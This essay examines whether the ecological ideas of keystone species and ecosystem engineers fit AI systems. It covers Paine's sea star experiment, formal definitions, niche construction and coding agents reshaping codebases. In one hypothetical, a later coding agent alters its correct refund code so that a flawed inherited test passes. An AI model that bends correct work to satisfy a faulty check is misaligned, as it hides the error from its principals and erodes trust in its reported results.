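# Keystone species and ecosystem engineers as an analogy for AI systems

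## What ecologists mean by keystone species and ecosystem engineers

A keystone species has a large effect on its community, much larger than expected from its abundance. An ecosystem engineer changes the availability of resources to other species by changing the physical state of materials, as a beaver does when it builds a dam. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed both terms for systems that change the markets, information flows and institutions around them, comparing these systems to a keystone sea star or a beaver. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on what the sea star and the beaver do, which ecologists have worked out in some detail but still debate.

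### A sea star on a rocky shore

In June 1963 Robert Paine, a zoologist at the University of Washington, began using a crowbar to pry every purple sea star off a stretch of rock at Mukkaw Bay, near the north-western tip of Washington State. The stretch was about eight metres long and two metres from top to bottom. The sea star, *Pisaster ochraceus*, eats barnacles, mussels and other shellfish. Paine kept the stretch clear of sea stars and left the neighbouring stretch alone. Ecologists call this a removal experiment. They take a species out of a community and attribute the difference from an intact comparison site to its absence.

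Space is scarce on such a shore because barnacles, mussels and seaweeds all need rock to hold on to. *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) reports that by September, with no sea star clearing the rock, acorn barnacles had taken 60 to 80% of the space. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding out the acorn barnacles. Most of the seaweeds were disappearing for lack of rock, and the chitons and larger limpets, molluscs that had grazed there, moved away. The number of species fell from 15 to 8, while the neighbouring stretch looked the same as before.

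Removing the sea star *Pisaster* also affected species it does not eat. A sponge and the sea slug that feeds on it disappeared, and anemones became scarcer, because all three had been living in the gaps left by the sea star's feeding. A small carnivorous snail, *Thais*, became 10 to 20 times as dense where the sea star had been removed, but diversity did not recover. A snail drills one barnacle at a time and leaves the husk in place, while a sea star can remove 20 to 60 barnacles together. Ecologists speak of functional redundancy when several species can do the same job, so that losing one changes little. The snails did not provide this redundancy, even though they ate the same food as the sea star.

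Popular accounts disagree about how fast this happened. Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on ‘Keystone Species’* gives three years for the fall to eight species and ten years for the mussels to take over the shore entirely. Scientific American's *The Man Whose Dynasty Changed Ecology* reports that the number of species halved within a year. Paine's paper doesn't state how long the fall took, but it was published at the start of 1966, so the fall took at most two and a half years. The mussel monoculture was still a prediction in that paper.

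Paine introduced the name later, after the palaeoecologist Estella Leopold told him the idea deserved an evocative one. In a short 1969 note, he called populations like the sea star's "the keystone of the community's structure", after the wedge-shaped stone at the top of an arch.

### From a name to a number

Over the next two decades, ecologists extended the label beyond predators to prey, pollinators, fruiting trees and burrowing mammals. Mills, Soule and Doak (1993) sorted these uses into five kinds in *The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation* and found the term too loosely defined for conservation policy. Different ecologists had applied it to species whose loss would lower diversity and to species whose loss would raise it.

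So in December 1994 a small conference met in Hilo, Hawaii, to settle on one meaning. Its members agreed that a keystone species must have a large effect on the community or ecosystem it lives in, and that the effect must be "much larger than would be expected from its abundance". Two years later Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, proposed a way to measure this, which they called community importance (CI):

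CI = [(tN − tD) / tN] × (1 / p)

Here t is a measurable trait of the community, such as the number of species or the rate at which its plants grow. tN is the trait's value in the intact community, and tD is its value after the species is gone. p is the species' proportional abundance before its deletion, usually measured as its biomass (the total weight of its living members) divided by the biomass of all the other species. The first bracket gives the proportion of the trait lost with the species, and dividing by p adjusts that loss for the species' abundance. A species whose effect is proportional to its abundance scores 1, or −1 if the trait increases after the deletion. A keystone has a score far above 1 in absolute value.

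Paine's counts give (15 − 8)/15, or about 0.47. He published no biomass figures for the sea stars, so any value for p is an assumption. Suppose they made up 1% of the living weight on the rock. Then community importance is 0.47/0.01, or about 47. Now suppose that the same seven species had disappeared after the removal of something that made up 50% of the weight. The score is 0.47/0.5, or about 0.9. The damage is identical, but the second species had roughly the effect that its bulk would predict. Ecologists call that a dominant species, one with a large effect because it is abundant, and a dominant species is not a keystone. Power and colleagues put forest trees, giant kelp, prairie grass and reef-building corals in this class. (On their strict reading of p, as a ratio to everything else, a species with half of all the biomass has a p of 1 and scores only 0.47. At 1% the two readings hardly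 differ.)

A high community importance score does not by itself make a species a keystone, because dividing by a tiny p can make a small effect look important. If a microbe accounts for a millionth of the biomass and removing it changes the trait by a tenth of one percent, its community importance is 1,000. Power and colleagues give the example of a cold virus that makes wildebeest sneeze. Its effect may be far larger than its biomass would suggest, but it is not a keystone, whereas a distemper virus that kills lions might be. They therefore also require the total effect, before dividing by p, to be large enough to detect in a noisy natural system and to shape how that system works. They set no numerical threshold for either condition because they thought it was too early, and they described the positions of the species on their diagram as educated guesses.

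The score also depends heavily on the choice of t. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, re-examined Paine's counts, which covered only species that hold on to the bare rock. Mussel beds also shelter animals that attach to the shells, burrow in the silt underneath or move about in the spaces between. At Tatoosh Island, close to Paine's site, ecologists who counted all of these found about 45 species where sea stars were present and more than 300 where they were absent. With those numbers and the same assumed 1%, the sea star's score changes from about +47 to about −570. It still looks like a keystone, with an even larger effect, but one that reduces diversity. Paine said in 1966 that he had no data on the smaller animals, and later made clear that his counts covered only occupants of the rock itself. Lafferty and Suchanek found that about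 1% of the papers citing him mention this.

### Animals and plants that build

Those mussels take up space that other species could use but create far more of it in the process, which makes them ecosystem engineers. Jones, Lawton and Shachak introduced the term in *Organisms as Ecosystem Engineers* (1994) because ecology textbooks had chapters on competition, predation, parasitism and mutualism but almost nothing on organisms that create habitats for others. They define ecosystem engineers as organisms that directly or indirectly modulate the availability of resources, other than themselves, to other species by changing the physical state of living or non-living materials.

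Jones and colleagues' standard example is the beaver. A beaver turns living trees into dead trees in a dam, and the dam makes a pond. The pond then changes the supply of water, sediment and nutrients to many other organisms. This counts as engineering because a change in the state of some material alters the flow of resources other than the beaver's own body. Jones and colleagues call this type of engineer allogenic, because it changes materials outside its own body. A woodpecker is a simpler example. It drills holes in wood, and birds and bats that cannot drill then nest or roost in them.

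An autogenic engineer changes its surroundings through its own body. Growing corals form reefs that slow currents and alter how silt settles, and growing trees form forests that change the wind, light and humidity beneath the canopy. The paper gives the example of a clam that lives among seagrass. The clam does not eat the seagrass or need it as a surface to live on, but its growth and survival depend on the plants because they change the currents and so, perhaps, the food that reaches it.

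The words "other than themselves" mean that an organism is not engineering when the resource it provides is its own body, whether as leaves, fruit, meat or a corpse. *Positive and negative effects of organisms as physical ecosystem engineers* (Jones, Lawton and Shachak, 1997) explicitly excludes both feeding relations and competition for resources. A coral is food for some animals and a breakwater for others, but only its role as a breakwater makes it an engineer.

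Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of ecosystem engineering are blurry. Cows, for example, turn grass into cow pats, which a rich community of invertebrates colonises, partly for food and partly for shelter. Jones and colleagues are willing to call the cow an engineer because the pats provide shelter, though they grant that this is an unconventional way to see a cow. In such cases, they suggest asking whether treating something as engineering improves understanding.

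Ecosystem engineers tend to affect other species without being affected in return. Beavers make life possible for numerous pond animals, which do little to beavers. Land species upstream lose their habitat to the water and have no way to resist. Sometimes the effects do return to the engineer, as when gophers disturb soil and so favour the plants they like to eat, but according to the 1997 paper this does not always happen. Jones and colleagues also count a hoofprint that fills with rainwater as accidental engineering, with the same kind of short-term ecological consequences as a pond that benefits its maker.

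A species can be a keystone, an engineer, both or neither, because "keystone" describes how large a species' effect is relative to its biomass, while "engineer" describes how the effect comes about. Beavers are both by the criteria of Power and colleagues, but they would not have counted as keystones in Paine's original sense, which referred to a predator that holds down a dominant competitor. Jones and colleagues call some single tree species of northern forests both engineers and keystones, because the forest would not exist without them. Under the Hilo definition, the same trees are engineers and dominants, since their effect is roughly proportional to their biomass. The Hilo definition is the better one to keep, because without it "keystone" comes to mean "important". A keystone species can also protect an engineer. Sea otters are a keystone because they eat the urchins that would otherwise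 strip away the kelp, and the kelp calms the water for other species.

### Niche construction

Evolutionary biologists have a related idea, niche construction, the process by which organisms alter their environment and so alter the selection acting on themselves and others. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman published a book on it in 2003. Some biologists treat "niche construction" and "ecosystem engineering" as different fields' names for the same thing, but the distinction is worth keeping. Someone studying beavers as ecosystem engineers looks at which species gain and lose water, silt and shelter when a dam goes up, while someone studying their niche construction looks at which beavers and frogs leave more offspring over many generations because ponds are part of their environment.

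The 2003 book also popularized the term ecological inheritance, for an altered environment that organisms pass on to later generations. Beaver wetlands may persist for centuries, so a beaver born today can inherit a pond as well as its parents' genes. Unlike the genes, the pond can come from any beaver that lived there before, related or not, and all the other residents of the valley inherit it too.

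Niche construction is a broader and looser concept than ecosystem engineering. Odling-Smee and his co-authors include moving to a new place, which changes the conditions an animal faces but not the place itself. They also include using up a food supply, which Jones and colleagues rule out. Philosophers have complained that the concept covers too much. Pearce (2011), in *Ecosystem engineering, experiment, and evolution*, thinks that most of this complaint doesn't apply to ecosystem engineering because it is broad but has clear limits, and recommends those limits as a guide to a narrower concept of niche construction.

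### How secure the concepts are

Ecologists themselves have criticized how the keystone label is used. Ishana Shukla, then a graduate student at the University of Victoria, could not find a list of keystone species, so she compiled one of 230 species from 157 studies. Her analysis recorded which species had been called keystones but did not check whether they deserved the label. Bruce Menge, a former student of Paine's, told Quanta Magazine that researchers face no standard when they call their study organism a keystone. In *The keystone species concept*, Cottee-Jones and Whittaker (2012) attribute part of the problem to the Hilo definition itself. They argue that nearly every species makes up a very small part of its community's biomass, so almost any top predator could qualify. They would rather define a keystone as a species of demonstrable importance for ecosystem function and stop claiming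 that the term is precise. That loses the contrast with dominant species, which was the most useful part of the concept. Their objection does hold against the formula used alone, which is why the second condition, a large total effect, is necessary.

They are also right that Paine's evidence was thin by present standards. He had only one cleared stretch of shore and one comparison. He ran no parallel experiments on other species at the site, so his inference that no other consumer there mattered as much rested on indirect evidence.

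Later work confirmed the effect in some places. On the Oregon coast, Menge and his colleagues found that *Pisaster* was a keystone on headlands exposed to heavy waves. In sheltered spots its predation was weak or absent, and at one of them shifting sand killed the mussels instead. Some of these sites lay only tens of metres apart. Further north, in Alaska, the mussel that the sea star prefers does not occur, and Paine came to describe *Pisaster* there as "just another sea star". Mills and colleagues had argued in 1993 that the term suggests a property of the species itself, when the role also depends on the species' setting and neighbours.

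Whether a species is a keystone depends partly on whether its neighbours can do the same job. On South Pacific islands where people have exterminated the large fruit-eating birds, fruit bats are probably the only animals left that can spread the big seeds of forest trees, and there the bats are keystones. Where the birds survive, the bats probably are not, even though the bats themselves are no different. Communities of microbes may have much more redundancy. Yang-Yu Liu of Harvard Medical School trained a deep learning model on data from gut, mouth, soil and coral microbes and used it to estimate the effect of losing each species in turn. The highest score was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Liu suspects that microbes are so redundant that few of them are hard to replace. The removals were simulated, so the result depends on the model's accuracy.

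Real removal experiments are expensive and slow. In one desert study, strong effects appeared only after kangaroo rats had been excluded for more than ten years, and by then the funding had ended. Removing one species at a time is also not enough, because losing several unremarkable species together may have as much effect as losing a keystone. Testing every combination in a community of just 15 species would take more than 32,000 treatments.

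The best-known keystone story is disputed for similar reasons. Wolves returned to Yellowstone National Park in 1995, some seventy years after people had wiped them out there. In the popular version, they thinned out the elk and scared them away from the streams, the willows grew back, and beavers and songbirds followed. In 2024 Thompson Hobbs and colleagues reported on a field experiment of roughly twenty years, in which they fenced browsing animals out of some plots and built small artificial dams to raise the water table in others. They concluded that the return of large predators had not restored the willows along the small streams of the park's northern range. During the decades without wolves, the beavers had disappeared, the streams had cut down into their beds and the water table had dropped, and reducing the number of elk could not reverse those changes. In 2025 William Ripple and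 colleagues argued that the effect was strong, citing a rise of about 1,500% in the crown volume of willows between 2001 and 2020. Daniel MacNulty and colleagues replied that the volumes were calculated from plant height, which made part of the argument circular, and that the samples from different years did not come from matching sites.

The experiment is the stronger evidence for the streams that Hobbs studied because it manipulated browsing and water separately, whereas a before-and-after comparison has to distinguish their effects from those of elk hunting, weather and many other factors. It provides less evidence about larger rivers or the rest of the park. Either way, a community that changed when a keystone species left may not change back when the species returns.

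Every organism alters its physical surroundings somehow, so critics object that the term "ecosystem engineer" excludes nothing. Jones and colleagues had already addressed this in 1994 by explaining how engineers differ in impact. An engineer's impact depends on what each individual does over its lifetime, how dense and widespread the population is, how long it has been at the site, how long its structures last after it has gone, and how many resource flows and dependent species those structures affect. A songbird's nest scores low on nearly all of these factors, while the large earth mounds left by burrowing rodents, which last for thousands of years, score high. The 1997 paper states that engineering can be significant or trivial. That seems right, since all animals eat and feeding is still a useful concept. But calling X an ecosystem engineer conveys very little without saying what X builds,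 how long it lasts and who depends on it.

Others objected that "engineering" implies intent. *The Concept of Organisms as Ecosystem Engineers Ten Years On* (Wright and Jones, 2006) addressed this and the other criticisms, and reported that the concept was quickly gaining acceptance anyway. As it spread, people used the term loosely, as they had used "keystone". A conference paper, *Beavers are engineers; trees are not*, surveyed 2,208 publications from 1994 to 2016 that used the term and found that only 53% dealt mainly with engineering processes or their consequences. Many of the others used it only as a keyword, or confused it with feeding relations or keystone species.

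### What an analogy claims

An analogy explains one domain, the target, through a more familiar one, the source. It claims that certain relations in the source have matching relations in the target, and where they match, conclusions may carry across. "Keystone" was already an analogy before anyone writing on AI used it. Paine's source was an arch and his target was a shore, and in both, one small part makes a great difference to the whole. That similarity suggested a good experiment, removing that part. Other features of the arch did not carry over. An arch collapses without its keystone, whereas the stretch of shore that Paine cleared of *Pisaster* ended up with more living matter than before, but fewer species. Every stone arch needs its keystone, but the role of *Pisaster* depends on place, since it is a keystone on the headland and an ordinary predator nearby.

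Calling an AI system a keystone makes ecology the source of the analogy and, say, a market the target. Each term in the formula then needs a counterpart: some trait of the market, the value of that trait with and without the system, and a measure of the system's abundance. Abundance is hard to match because nothing in a market obviously corresponds to biomass. If counterparts can be found and the same relations hold, withdrawing the system should change the market by far more than the system's size suggests, the change should reach firms that never dealt with it, and the same system may not matter much in another market.

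Calling an AI system an ecosystem engineer is a different claim, and the analogy needs different counterparts: something whose state the system changes, a resource that becomes scarcer or more plentiful as a result, and others who depend on that resource whether or not they use the system. A chatbot that answers a user's question provides a resource directly, as a leaf does for a caterpillar, and direct provision is not engineering. If its answers also change what everyone else can find, the chatbot may be acting as an ecosystem engineer, as a beaver does by building a dam.

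Fitting either definition would not show that an AI system is alive, that natural selection had any part in making it, or that its surroundings are better off with it there. Beavers are ecosystem engineers both for the frogs that benefit from their ponds and for the flooded trees that the ponds harm.

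## The view that AI systems are ecosystem engineers

Writers who call AI systems ecosystem engineers focus mostly on the lasting changes the systems make. A codebase reorganised by a chatbot, or a new way of checking facts, can remain in use for years, and people who never used the chatbot then have to work with it. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, has given one of the most developed accounts of this kind, though he doesn't call AI an ecosystem engineer.

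### Rainey's three routes

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is interested in the rare events in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of something larger that reproduces as a whole. Free-living bacteria became mitochondria this way, the parts of our cells that supply energy. In that case the partners began as separate lineages. Rainey asks whether a lineage could instead make its own future partner, as humans have made AI. "Autogenic" in his title means that the new part comes from within the lineage. (Jones and colleagues' autogenic engineers, such as corals, are something else.)

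Rainey describes three routes by which AI could enter human evolution. In the first, AI systems help to run human affairs but never reproduce. Their developers keep retraining and updating them, so improvements accumulate in the same system. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks present language models broadly fit it. He likens the updating to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive what their parents acquired during life. Because people communicate and make decisions through these systems, which he calls durable infrastructures, the systems can change which people thrive, and so change the selection acting on humans. In this account, AI resembles a beaver's dam more than the beaver, since humans built it and live with the results. A coral reef may be a closer comparison, because the reef is both the engineer and the structure.

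In another scenario, AI systems do reproduce. They vary, some variants do better than others, and humans form partnerships with them that resemble symbioses between species. The interests of humans and AI lineages might then conflict, so each would need ways to police the other.

The remaining route is inheritance within families. Rainey imagines a society whose institutions give every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. He contrasts this system with a dam, which can outlive its builders and affect their descendants but stays part of the environment. An AI system that parents reliably passed on would be part of what children inherit, and selection could act on the human and the AI as a pair. He adds that humans would not be guaranteed the leading role in such a pair. The bacteria that became mitochondria, for example, lost most of their genes and came under the control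 of the cell nucleus.

Companies may already offer suitable conditions for something similar. They vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company encoded its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, people could copy that system elsewhere and hire new staff around it, creating a company that resembles its parent. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that reproduced most successfully.

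Rainey calls his analysis speculative, and there won't be evidence about human evolution for a long time, because a human generation takes more than twenty years and chatbots have been in wide use for about four. But much of the case for seeing AI systems as ecosystem engineers doesn't depend on selection on human genes. Ecosystem engineering requires only that resources become more or less available to others, which can happen in a week.

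### Codebases, knowledge and "niche partners"

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) look for the effect on that shorter scale. Their paper, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the AI agents of early 2026 niche constructors. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools and accounts. One of their cases is Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which reshapes the codebases it works on and so changes what it can do there later. The others are OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people have connected to robots, and nanochat, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's small project for training language models. AI agents made 110 improvements to nanochat's code in twelve hours, which changed the tools for training later models.

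Baciak and colleagues limit this claim. They see existing trends getting stronger, and they don't think AI systems have begun to redesign their own architectures and objectives. They also assert the feedback without measuring it. None of their cases compares agents in a codebase that earlier agents have reshaped with agents in one that earlier agents haven't.

*Epistemic* niche construction concerns what people know and how they find it out. *Technology Design for Epistemic Niche Construction in the AI Era* describes it as a process in which people build the representations, tools, practices and values that sustain their knowledge work, and these then reshape how they think. According to the paper, generative AI differs from earlier tools in three ways: its representations are opaque, it generates new material, and it runs on a different substrate from the human mind. Each difference can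 enrich or erode a person's niche. In this account, the engineers are humans, and AI is one of the materials they build with.

The phrase "niche partner" comes from *From "Tool" to "Niche Partner"*, an essay on AI ethics that also uses "environment engineer" and treats both as metaphors. It attributes AI's power to shape people's surroundings to its computing abilities, and AI's goals and effects to the companies and states that control it. It therefore proposes remedies aimed at owners, including antitrust enforcement and public options for infrastructure. Ecologists don't have to ask who owns a beaver, but ownership matters for an AI system because a firm can change what the system does overnight.

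### The mapping, step by step

In the table, each part of the ecological definition has its counterpart in AI, and the last row gives how long the change lasts.

| Part | Beaver | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The beaver | The system, together with the firm that runs it |
| Material changed | Trees, which become a dam | Files, records and other things that people share |
| Resource affected | Still water and silt become plentiful, dry land scarce | Whatever others need to get from the changed material |
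| Third parties | Frogs, flooded trees | People and programs that don't use the system |
| Persistence | A wetland can last for centuries | Until someone rewrites or deletes the material |

Suppose a firm that sells bicycles online keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of files and their history. In March it sets a coding agent to correct how the shop calculates refunds. Such a job can change many parts of the repository, since by early 2026 Claude Code was chaining about 21 tool calls per task without human help, according to Baciak and colleagues. The agent corrects the calculation, moves all the code that handles money into one new file, and writes forty tests, small programs that fail if the calculation goes wrong. It also adds a page of conventions, under which anyone who works there next should use the new file and store every price in whole cents.

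The corrected refund is direct provision, because the firm asked for it. The other changes are ecosystem engineering. Before March, a developer who changed the payment code had to check by hand that refunds still worked. The tests now check this in seconds, so feedback on changes has become a plentiful resource. The freedom to handle amounts differently has become scarcer, however. When the firm opens a shop in Kuwait, where the currency has three decimal places, the developer there has to break the convention or work around it.

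That developer may never have used the agent. The supplier has never used it either, but its program now has to read the shop's prices in cents. In June the firm cancels its subscription, and the file, the tests and the conventions remain. In September another company's agent reads the page of conventions and follows it, inheriting the altered repository as a newly arrived beaver inherits a pond.

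An agent's mistakes can also outlast it and shape the work of the agents that inherit them. Suppose one of the forty tests expects a refund that is a cent too low. The September agent writes a correct calculation, the test fails, and the agent changes its code to make the test pass.

Coding agents are made of code, configurations and model parameters, and they also produce code, so changes to an agent need to be distinguished from changes to the programs it works on. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), an agent evolves only if a change persists in how it solves later tasks, and changing a program does not by itself meet that condition. In the bicycle shop, only the agent's surroundings have changed. If the firm copied the page of conventions into the agent's permanent settings, the agent would have changed too, and it would be much harder to separate the agent (the beaver)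 from its surroundings (the pond).

### When engineers use up their habitat

Some ecosystem engineers can survive only in habitat they make, and that habitat doesn't last. In the mid-1990s, William Gurney built a mathematical model of this with John Lawton, who had helped introduce the term "ecosystem engineer". Franco and Fontanari (2016), in *The spatial dynamics of ecosystem engineers*, rewrote the model to move forward one generation at a time.

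The model divides a fixed stock of habitat, T, into three states. Virgin habitat (V) is untouched and the engineers cannot yet live in it. Usable habitat (H) is what they have converted. Degraded habitat (D) is worn out. Each of the E engineers needs one unit of usable habitat. From one generation, t, to the next:

E(t+1) = E(t) × exp[r(1 − E(t)/H(t))]

H(t+1) = (1 − δ) × H(t) + C × V(t)

D(t+1) = (1 − ρ) × D(t) + δ × H(t)

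V(t+1) = (1 − C) × V(t) + ρ × D(t)

where C = 1 − exp(−αE(t)/T)

In the first equation, the population grows when there is more usable habitat than engineers and shrinks when there is less, at a speed set by r. C is the share of virgin habitat that the engineers convert in a generation, and α measures how productive they are. Each generation, a fraction δ of the usable habitat degrades, and a fraction ρ of the degraded habitat becomes virgin again.

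Whether the engineers can persist depends first on α and δ. When engineers are few and nearly all the habitat is virgin, each one converts about α units per generation, while the one unit it lives on decays at rate δ. If α is smaller than δ, the engineers lose habitat faster than they make it and die out, whatever the values of r and ρ. The land then returns to its virgin state.

If α is larger than δ, a lasting population is possible, but it may be small and live in a mostly degraded landscape. For example, with α = 1 and δ = 0.1, if a tenth of the degraded habitat recovers in each generation, the model's equilibrium has about 44% of the habitat usable, 12% virgin and 44% degraded. If only a hundredth recovers, about 8% is usable, 10% virgin and 81% degraded. In this model, slow recovery limits the number of engineers but doesn't drive them extinct.

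Ecosystem engineers can still destroy themselves by growing too quickly. The balance between population and habitat is always stable when the growth rate r is below 1 and never stable when it is above 2. The exact limit depends on the other parameters and lies between 2 − δ and 2. Beyond it, the population oscillates, at first regularly and then chaotically. With α = 1, δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, Franco and Fontanari found extinction once r passed about 3.4. A fast-growing population overshoots its habitat and crashes. While it is small, it converts very little new habitat, so its existing habitat decays before the population recovers. They also found that engineers that spread to neighbouring patches can avoid this extinction.

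In a repository, usable habitat would be code whose tests and conventions match what the program does. Degraded habitat would be code with outdated tests, or with instructions that refer to files that no longer exist. Under the model, agents would keep a codebase workable only if they put it in order faster than it goes stale, and a firm could keep running many agents in code that is mostly stale.

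I would expect the model to fit software poorly in two ways. Degraded habitat in the model recovers by itself, whereas somebody has to clean up stale code. Agents also don't die out when they lack good code, because the firm can keep paying for them or move them elsewhere. Franco and Fontanari also keep the degradation rate δ constant, although they think real habitats probably degrade faster when more engineers use them. The model suits systems that can't do without the thing they alter, which may include chatbots that learn from text written by earlier chatbots.

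### Three tests

Almost any widely used system changes something, so the label "ecosystem engineer" is useful only if some systems don't qualify. Three tests for whether a system qualifies follow from the ecology.

1. Does the system change conditions for third parties, and not only for its users?
2. Does the change outlast the system?
3. Does the change feed back on later systems?

The third-party test comes from Jones and colleagues' definition, which concerns resources for *other* species. A chatbot that gives a man bad advice and loses him money has harmed a user, but to pass the test a system has to alter what non-users can find, afford or do. Those non-users need not be alive when the change happens. As Grace van Deelen reported in Eos in 2025, the palaeoecologist Kate Lyons and her colleagues have proposed the term "Earth system engineers" for organisms and processes that alter the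 whole planet, often for species that they "don't even coexist with". Single-celled organisms, for example, began to fill the air with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, and animals now depend on it. Erle Ellis, an ecologist who did not work on the proposal, told Eos that there is no sharp division between engineering an ecosystem and engineering a planet.

Persistence is a matter of degree. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026) gives the example of a termite mound, which grows along with its colony but may go on affecting the ground around it for millennia. Most models of niche construction leave out such legacies because they assume that the environment changes at the same pace as the population. For an AI system, the practical test is what remains after someone switches it off. The bicycle shop's tests and conventions remain. Rainey's durable infrastructures are harder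 to judge because their developers never stop updating them, and some of their effects may last only as long as the updates continue.

An AI system can be an ecosystem engineer even if the changes it makes to its environment do not affect later systems. Niche construction does require this feedback, as do most of the larger claims about AI reshaping its own future.

### AI-written code as an inheritance

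AI companies are a good place to look for feedback because their systems now write much of the code there. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Whoever develops the next model at these firms, human or AI, increasingly works in code that earlier models wrote, which is a fairly plain form of ecological inheritance.

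It is harder to tell whether what AI systems leave to their successors speeds up AI development. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some components, and humans remained involved. On 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The formal assessment deserves more weight than an interview for the period it covers, although Kavukcuoglu was speaking later.

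The evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the writer Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace the reasoning. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work but does not operate fully autonomously in any part that the company measured.

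Even a doubling would not settle the ecological question, because an AI system can speed up research simply by doing more work, as an extra employee would. Feedback through the environment occurs when a later system does better or worse because of the code, tests and tools that earlier systems left in place. None of these figures separates the two effects. To separate them, someone would have to put the same new model to work in two copies of a codebase, one as earlier agents left it and one without their changes. This would be a removal experiment much like Paine's, but far easier to run.

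### Does changing information count?

The main objection to the whole view is that AI mostly changes information, as when a coding agent rewrites text, while Jones and colleagues require a change in the physical state of materials, as when a beaver turns a tree into a dam. Later ecological writing keeps that condition. For example, *Scaling the human niche* (2025) describes engineers as affecting other species through the physical construction of artefacts and the modification of materials.

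One reply is that an agent that edits a file does change the state of a material, because every file is a physical pattern in some chip or disk. This is true, but phone calls and birdsong also change the state of materials, so by this standard all communication would be ecosystem engineering.

A more promising argument is that information can be a resource. A developer needs to know which file calculates refunds, much as a frog needs still water. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes niches made largely of information. Scientific paradigms fix the concepts and standards that determine which ideas can develop, and a person's usual news sources affect what they come across and trust next. In *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026), ecological inheritance depends on the informational structure of the altered environment, not on what its makers are made of. If so, programs as well as beavers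 can leave an ecological inheritance.

The reply that information counts as a resource answers only half of the objection. Information may well be the resource that becomes plentiful or scarce, but the definition of ecosystem engineering also requires a physical change to bring this about. The reply also relies on work on niche construction, which has no such requirement. Each concept therefore fits AI only partly. Ecosystem engineering doesn't require selection, so it suits changes that take weeks, but it does require a physical change. Niche construction can include information, but it requires altered selection. For AI, that has to mean selection among programs, firms or ideas, unless the claim is about the much slower process of human evolution.

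The sensible course is to amend the definition openly to cover changes to the state of any medium that others share, while keeping the rule that excludes direct provision. The definition would then include the bicycle shop's agent but not a chatbot that only answers its user. Jones has not proposed this amendment. He told Eos that a broader framework could be useful, but he was talking about the effects of life on the planet.

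Building and running data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, fits the definition of ecosystem engineering as it stands. Construction crews replace soil with concrete and change where the rain runs off, and the cooling equipment releases heat into the air or water nearby. These physical changes affect plants, animals and neighbours who may never use AI. Using water and electricity is consumption, which the definition leaves out, however much it matters to others on the same supply. The ecosystem engineers are mostly the people who plan and build the data centre.

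## The view that some AI systems are keystones, and what happens when one is removed

Calling an AI system a keystone is a stronger claim than calling it an ecosystem engineer, because an engineer's effect may be trivial. The claim is also easier to check, because Paine's removal method applies fairly directly to AI systems. Since 2023, a government ban and a series of server faults have cut users off from ChatGPT, and economists have measured the effects.

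### Keystone firms and hub banks

Iansiti and Levien (2004) applied the word "keystone" to business in *Keystones and Dominators*, long before it was applied to AI. They looked at industries such as computing, where hundreds of firms may contribute to a single product, and classified firms by how they treat the others in their network. A niche firm does one narrow thing well. A dominator takes over other firms' work or keeps most of the value for itself. A keystone firm gives the others something to build on, and prospers because they do. They proposed judging the health of such a network by its productivity, its robustness and how readily new niches appear in it.

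Microsoft was Iansiti and Levien's best-known example of a keystone. It fits the ecology in one respect, since it led the computing industry with a very small share of the industry's stock-market value compared with IBM's share in the mid-1960s. The analogy is otherwise weaker. A keystone species can be bad for its neighbours, as the sea star is for the hundreds of small animals that live in mussel beds, whereas a keystone firm is good for its network by definition and counts as a dominator once it starts to harm it. (A dominator isn't the same as a dominant species, a term that refers only to abundance.) Iansiti and Levien wrote that they were not arguing that industries are ecosystems, only that biology offered vivid terms and some specific insights into the roles firms play. *Strategy as ecology* advised managers that a company shares the fate of its network, so a smart one pursues strategies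 that benefit everyone. A keystone may turn into a dominator, according to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web.

The ecologists May, Levin and Sugihara discussed a better-measured network, in banking, in *Ecology for bankers* (2008). They drew on a study of Fedwire, the system American banks use to pay one another. On an average day just over 5,000 banks used it. The average bank dealt with 15 others, while a few hubs dealt with thousands, and 66 banks accounted for 75% of the value of all transfers. In Fedwire, as in some networks of plants and pollinators, well-connected members deal mostly with poorly connected ones, a pattern that seems to make the plant and pollinator networks more stable. May and colleagues also took from ecology the ideas that compartments stop a disturbance from spreading, that redundancy makes a system robust, and that recovery tends to be much slower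 than collapse.

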